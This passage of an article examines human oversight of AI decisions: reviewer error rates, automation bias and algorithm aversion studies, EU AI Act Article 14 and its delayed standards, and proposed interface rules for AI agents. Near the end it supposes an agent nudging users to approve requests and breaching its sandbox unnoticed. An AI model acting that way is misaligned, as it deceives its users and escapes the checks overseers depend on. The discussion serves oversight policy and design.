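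More generally, let *e* be the share of outputs that are wrong, *h* the share of those errors that the reviewer reverses, and *f* the share of correct outputs that the reviewer reverses. Review reduces the number of errors only if

*eh* > (1 − *e*)*f*

In other words, more than half of the reversals must be right. With *e* at 10% and *h* at 50%, *f* has to stay below about 5.6%. If a new version errs in only 2% of cases and the reviewer still catches half the errors, *f* has to stay below about 1%. A reviewer who helped before an upgrade can therefore do harm after it while working the same way.

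Reviewer A overrides 95 outputs and reviewer B overrides 104, so override rates, though easy to log, hardly distinguish them. To learn which reviewer is helping, an organisation has to establish the right answer for at least a sample of cases.

The count also weights all mistakes equally. If missing a cancer is ten times as harmful as ordering an unnecessary follow-up, a doctor should override an "all clear" whenever the chance of cancer exceeds one in eleven. Even if most of these overrides turned out to be wrong, together they could still prevent more harm than they caused. And where there are more than two possible answers, a reviewer can spot an error and replace it with another wrong answer.

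### Accepting wrong advice

Automation bias is the tendency to rely too much on an automated system's output. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) note in *Automation Bias in the AI Act* that researchers had documented it in aviation long before current AI. They consider it hard to combat because its technical, psychological and social causes interact.

In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to classify mammograms with the help of suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

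| Radiologists' experience | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the most experienced group misclassified more than half of the scans for which the AI's suggestion was wrong. The figures do not include how many of those scans the same radiologists would have classified correctly without the AI, so part of the gap may come from harder images.

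Training people about AI does not seem to remove automation bias. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning* (Qazi et al., 2025) reports a randomised trial with 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course on AI. Physicians who received error-free advice from a language model averaged about 85% for diagnostic accuracy, while those whose advice contained planted errors in half the cases averaged about 73%. The trial was small and used written cases, and a hospital would not buy a system that is wrong half the time. But rarer errors would not necessarily be easier to catch, since they give a reviewer less reason to stay suspicious.

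### Rejecting right advice

Field studies have also found the opposite mistake, where people override recommendations they should have followed. In some American courts, an algorithm recommends whether to release a defendant before trial, and the judge can override it. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, estimated that 90% of the judges they studied did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and that most of those judges made overrides that were no better than random. The other 10% did better than the algorithm.

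These comparisons are difficult because some outcomes remain unknown. A judge who detains a defendant never learns whether that person would have returned to court, and a bank never learns whether a rejected applicant would have repaid. Angelova and colleagues had to estimate the missing outcomes statistically, so their result depends on the method they used.

Hiring managers show a similar pattern. In *Discretion in Hiring*, Hoffman, Kahn and Li (2018) examined 15 companies that had introduced a test to rate applicants for low-skilled service jobs. The more often managers overrode the test's recommendations, the less time their hires stayed. Length of stay is only one measure of a good hire, though these employers cared about it.

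A more encouraging case comes from child protection in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where call screeners decide which reports of possible neglect or abuse to investigate. A technical fault made the county's risk tool show some wrong scores. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, found that the screeners were less likely to follow the tool when its score was wrong, even where an override needed a supervisor's approval.

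The screeners had information beyond the score, including what the caller had told them. Angelova and colleagues likewise found signs that judges who overrode well were more likely to use relevant information the algorithm lacked, and less likely to overreact to striking events. A radiologist looking at the same image as the AI has no such independent check. The most useful question to ask about any proposed reviewer is probably what that person will know that the system does not.

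*When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled results from 106 experiments. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone, but worse than either people or the AI alone, whichever was better. The losses were concentrated in tasks that involved making a decision. Combining the two tended to help where people alone were better than the AI, and to hurt where the AI was better. This is to be expected, because a reviewer who is less accurate than the system has fewer errors to correct and more correct outputs to override by mistake.

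### Explanations, confidence and deciding first

An obvious remedy is to show users why the system made its recommendation. *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour et al., 2023) tested this with 457 hospital clinicians, who used written cases and chest X-rays to diagnose patients with breathing failure. Some saw only the AI's prediction, while others also saw which parts of the X-ray had influenced it. The researchers had deliberately biased some of the AI models.

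| AI model | Change in accuracy, prediction only | Change in accuracy, with explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | +2.9 points | +4.4 points |
| Biased | −11.3 points | −9.1 points |

The changes are relative to an unaided accuracy of 73%. With the biased models, the explanations should have helped the clinicians notice that the AI was relying on something irrelevant, but they recovered only about two percentage points of the lost accuracy, which could have been chance. An explanation helps a reviewer only if it looks different when the output is wrong and the reviewer can recognise the difference. Some Magentic-UI users had much the same difficulty, accepting wrong answers because the agent's process looked reasonable.

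In *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration*, Zhang, Liao and Bellamy (2020) found that showing people the AI's confidence in each case helped them judge when to trust it, but did not make the joint decisions more accurate. This is partly because knowing when the AI is unsure improves decisions only if people do better than the AI on those cases.

Confidence may be more useful for choosing which cases to review. Reviewer B, from the earlier example, catches 50% of errors and wrongly reverses 6% of correct outputs. If the 200 outputs with the lowest confidence contain 70 of the 100 errors and B reviews only those 200, B fixes 35 errors and wrongly reverses about 8 of the 130 correct outputs, a net gain of about 27 correct outputs. Reviewing all 1,000 would produce a net loss of 4. However, the other 800 outputs, in which the system had more confidence, contain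 30 errors that would go unreviewed. Checking a separate random sample of those outputs would at least give an estimate of how many errors they contain.

Another approach is to ask for the person's own judgement before showing the AI's. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested this alongside other designs in *To Trust or to Think*, an online experiment in which 199 people chose healthier substitutes for ingredients in meals. To make people think before relying on the AI, the designs asked them to decide first, made them wait or showed the AI's advice only on request. These designs reduced overreliance compared with ordinary explanations, but people gave the lowest ratings to the ones that reduced it most.

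Deciding first can also make people stick to their own answer. In *Who Goes First?* (Fogliato et al., 2022), 19 veterinary radiologists read X-rays with an AI. Those who recorded a provisional finding first agreed with the AI less often, whether or not it was right. When they disagreed with it, they were also less likely to ask for a colleague's opinion. The procedure therefore reduces wrong acceptances but increases wrong reversals, and it requires time for a full reading. It makes most sense where people accept far too many of the AI's recommendations and where wrong acceptances do more damage than wrong reversals.

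### Twelve graders oversee an AI

Most of these experiments measure decisions, but *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025) looked at what the work of overseeing is like. Its workshops involved four groups of three people, all with experience of grading in computer science or psychology. A language model had graded two exercises with 41 answers each, and the participants had 20 minutes to check its work on paper. In the computer science groups, the same model had also written the "student" answers.

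Participants had 20 minutes for 82 answers, or less than 15 seconds each. Most nevertheless began by grading every test themselves and comparing their grades with the AI's. They could not finish, and they described the work as inefficient and frustrating. One said the layout of the answers had brought back old habits of grading exams.

After reflection, the groups preferred to check only a selection of answers. Some would look at extreme cases, such as answers with no points or full points, where they expected the AI to do worse. One participant looked for students whom the AI had wrongly failed, and found the work more satisfying than the others did. Another had concentrated on answers with full marks, which seemed efficient, but felt bad about taking points away. Reviewers may therefore be more willing to look for grades that are too low than for grades that are too high, which would raise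 the average grade.

The groups wanted an interface to give them a clear idea of their role, insight into how the AI decides, a way to contribute meaningfully, and contact with other people or with the AI. They then built paper prototypes. Two groups left out the accept and reject buttons for individual tests, because a button on every test encourages users to grade every test. The prototypes included filters, confidence scores, reminders to take a break, and a "Board of Shame" for sharing odd answers with fellow graders. One group added a dancing penguin to make the AI feel more like a companion, but Faas and colleagues caution that a more human-like AI could increase bias.

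They turned these ideas into twelve design considerations, using a psychological model of what makes work satisfying. The workshops did not measure how many grading errors people caught, so the prototypes' effect on accuracy is unknown. A reviewer who enjoys the job may stay attentive longer, but could also spend the time on the answers that are fun to read.

### What Article 14 requires

The European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of AI systems it classes as high-risk. These include systems used in hiring, credit scoring, education and access to essential services, as well as AI in certain regulated products such as medical devices. The Act distinguishes the provider, which develops the system, from the deployer, which uses it.

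The text is on the European Commission's *Article 14* page. Providers must design high-risk systems, including their interfaces, so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people who oversee a system must be able to:

1. understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it for anomalies and malfunctions
2. remain aware of their possible tendency to over-rely on its output
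3. interpret the output correctly
4. decide not to use the system in a particular situation, or disregard, override or reverse its output
5. intervene, or interrupt the system with a "stop" button or similar procedure that brings it to a halt in a safe state.

The provider can build these measures into the system or specify measures for the deployer to put in place.

Disregarding a recommendation and reversing one require different things of a design. A caseworker who disregards a recommendation decides without it. Reversing one that has stopped a family's benefit means restoring the payments and correcting any records the decision affected. A safe stop is also harder to define for a system that processes benefit claims than for a machine with moving parts. If staff halt the system, claims go unpaid until somebody handles them, so a safe state requires people who can take over the cases.

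Article 14 also bars deployers of remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd against a list, from acting on a match unless at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. If each person accepts half of all false matches and their mistakes are independent, both will accept a quarter of them. The second check adds little if the same resemblance fools both people. The rule does not apply in policing, migration, border control or asylum where it is disproportionate under the law.

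Laux and Ruschemeier believe that Article 14 is the first provision of EU law to name a cognitive bias. They find it somewhat arbitrary that the article names only automation bias, since overseers are subject to others. They mention algorithm aversion, a reluctance to rely on algorithms that can lead people to reject correct outputs. The Act has a warning for overseers about wrongly accepting outputs but no comparable one about wrongly reversing them, although reviewer B does harm through wrongful reversals.

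Laux and Ruschemeier also argue that the duty falls partly on the wrong party. The provider has to enable awareness of the bias, but the bias arises at the deployer, where workload and incentives shape how people decide. Article 26 does require deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them. Enforcement would still be difficult, because showing that a reviewer over-relied on a system requires knowing what the unbiased decision would have been, which is unknown for many decisions. Physicians with 20 hours of AI training still followed planted errors, which suggests that awareness is a weak safeguard.

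Article 14 of the EU AI Act does not require a person to check every output, but the EU's data protection law restricts significant decisions based solely on automated processing. A lender whose staff review only the least certain credit decisions may therefore need another legal basis for the rest.

### Dates and standards

The oversight rules do not apply yet. They were due to take effect on 2 August 2026, but the Digital Omnibus, an amending law in force since 27 July 2026, postponed them. According to The Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026), they will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, which include recruitment, credit, education and law enforcement, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products, such as medical devices and lifts, that are covered by the safety laws in Annex I.

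A high-risk system already on the market before the Act's requirements for it take effect falls under the Act only if its design changes significantly afterwards. A private employer could keep using an unchanged hiring tool from 2027 without Article 14 ever applying to it. A separate rule covers systems meant for public authorities.

The Omnibus did not change the wording of Article 14, but it allows the European Commission to limit Articles 9 to 15 for certain products where other EU safety law gives equal or better protection (Council of the EU, 2026). The Commission has until 2 August 2027 to specify which products. The Omnibus also states that the Act's general duty to promote AI literacy among staff does not require companies to guarantee any particular level of literacy.

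Mondaq's *EU AI Act* reports that, under the Commission's 2026 draft guidelines, adding a human reviewer does not take a system out of the high-risk category, because a person's involvement does not change what the system is for. The draft would also treat several linked systems or agents as one system if together they materially influence a decision about an individual.

Technical standards are meant to turn Article 14 into requirements engineers can test. A company that follows a harmonised standard, one that the Commission has requested and cited in the EU's Official Journal, is presumed to meet the corresponding legal requirement. The first such standard for the AI Act, EN 18286, became applicable on 14 October 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert. It covers companies' quality management, as Arthur Cox's *Horizon Scanner* (2026) explains, and gives no presumption of compliance with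 the human oversight requirements.

The oversight standard, prEN 18229-3, was published in draft in August 2026, and German comments were due by 7 October. The table of contents in *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), from the German standards body DIN, lists three kinds of measure: reviewing outputs afterwards, intervening after an alert, and monitoring continuously. It has separate clauses on disregarding, overriding and reversing an output and on reaching a safe state. Others cover the time available to react, overloaded overseers, and cases in which a person cannot technically intervene in real time. One clause covers testing for automation bias, which could go further than the Act's requirement that overseers be aware of it.

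The standards are late, and the recitals of the Omnibus give this as one reason for the postponement. The postponed legal dates are fixed, whether or not the oversight standard is ready. In October 2025 CEN and CENELEC, the two European bodies responsible, decided to speed up. Their *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) explains that they may skip the final vote on a standard if its public enquiry goes well, and leave the comments for the next version. If they do this with the oversight standard, its first edition could contain faults that reviewers have already reported.

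### Green's criticism

Even a well-drafted oversight rule may wrongly assume that people can oversee algorithms effectively. Green (2021), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, examined 41 laws, proposals and guidance documents from around the world, all of which make this assumption. Some restrict decisions made solely by machine, some call for officials to keep their discretion, and the most demanding call for meaningful human review. Green reads the research as showing that people mostly cannot do what these policies expect.

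He argues that such rules can therefore do harm. A welfare agency might face strong objections to an error-prone algorithm that cuts benefits by itself. Adding a caseworker who can override each cut weakens those objections, even though the algorithm is no better and the caseworker may rarely catch its mistakes. When a family wrongly loses its benefit, the agency and the software vendor can blame the caseworker.

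The grading workshops show how easily this could happen. The researchers told participants that university regulations required a person to check the AI's grades, then gave them less than 15 seconds per answer. If a student had complained about a real examination graded this way, the university could have pointed to its human overseer, although no overseer could have checked a grade properly in that time.

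Green proposes moving the main safeguard from the individual reviewer to the institution, while keeping human oversight and still allowing governments to use algorithms. Before adopting an algorithm for high-stakes decisions, an agency would have to justify it in writing and show evidence that the planned human oversight works. The public would then review the justification, and the agency could not use the algorithm without approval. If an algorithm violates fundamental rights or is unsuited to the decision, adding a human reviewer would not make it acceptable.

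The child protection screeners did notice wrong scores, which suggests that people can oversee some systems under some conditions. Faas and colleagues cite a philosophical account by Sterz and others that names four such conditions. The overseer needs the power to change the outcome, enough knowledge to recognise a problem, control over their own conduct (which fatigue can undermine), and the intention to do the job properly. A reviewer who has an override button but no time to read the file can change the outcome but lacks the knowledge to recognise a problem.

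An organisation can check these conditions in practice, and time is the easiest to check. If a fair review of a test answer takes two minutes, 82 answers need two hours and 44 minutes, and a reviewer given 20 minutes can fairly review only about ten. Information means access to the file, the applicant or the patient, so that the reviewer can learn something the system did not use. A reviewer with formal authority to override may have little authority in practice, for example if accepting a recommendation takes one click while overriding it takes a form and a supervisor's signature.

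An organisation can plant errors to test whether the reviewers catch them. Airport security does this with software that inserts fictional weapons into X-ray images of luggage. A benefits agency could add invented claims, whose correct answers it knows, to the normal workload, then count how many planted errors staff reverse and how many correct outputs they wrongly reverse. It would need to plant enough errors to estimate the catch rate precisely. If reviewers catch 10 of 20 planted errors, the true rate could plausibly be from about 27% to 73%, whereas catching 100 of 200 narrows the range to between 43% and 57%.

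This test addresses much of Green's first objection, since he asks for such evidence, but less of his second. An agency could show that its caseworkers reduce a bad algorithm's errors from 100 to 60 and present the result as proof that the algorithm is safe. The agency would also need to compare those 60 errors with the number caseworkers make without the algorithm, and to decide who is responsible for the mistakes that remain.

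### Regulating the interface directly

Most of the Act's high-risk rules would not apply to an ordinary agent that books travel or edits files for its user. Feng and colleagues propose regulating what such agents show their users and which controls they offer. Legislators have regulated single interface elements before. Several countries require marketing emails to include an unsubscribe button, and accessibility laws require interfaces that people with visual or motor impairments can use.

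A study of 22 agent systems derived six features that a law could require. Four are a visible record of the agent's work, controls for interrupting it and taking over, a mode that makes the user watch it on sensitive sites, and user-written rules about when it must ask. The fifth is a memory that users can inspect and edit. If an agent wrongly infers that its user always prefers the cheapest hotel, it will repeat the mistake on every trip until the user finds and deletes the entry, so a law might limit how many clicks it takes to reach the entry. The sixth is a display of whether the agent is working inside a sandbox and whether the sandbox is still intact.

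Feng and colleagues recommend starting with features that companies have little commercial reason to provide. Many developers already show an agent's steps because users like to see them, but few report the state of the sandbox. Feng and colleagues also call for technical, policy and design experts to work together, for studies of how such rules affect users, and for safety institutes and independent evaluators to check that products comply.

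Rules of this kind are attractive because an inspector can see whether a button exists. Green's objection applies to them too, since a company could install every required feature and point to it when something goes wrong. Feng and colleagues acknowledge that a feature could be present and still fail. An agent might nudge its user towards approving a request, a poor measure of sandbox health could reassure people about a sandbox that the agent has already breached, and a user in watch mode may not be paying attention.

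The rules for cars suggest a partial solution because they require an override and specify how it must perform. A similar rule for AI agents could limit how many actions an agent may complete after the user presses stop. An evaluator could count these actions on a live system while payments and file changes are under way.
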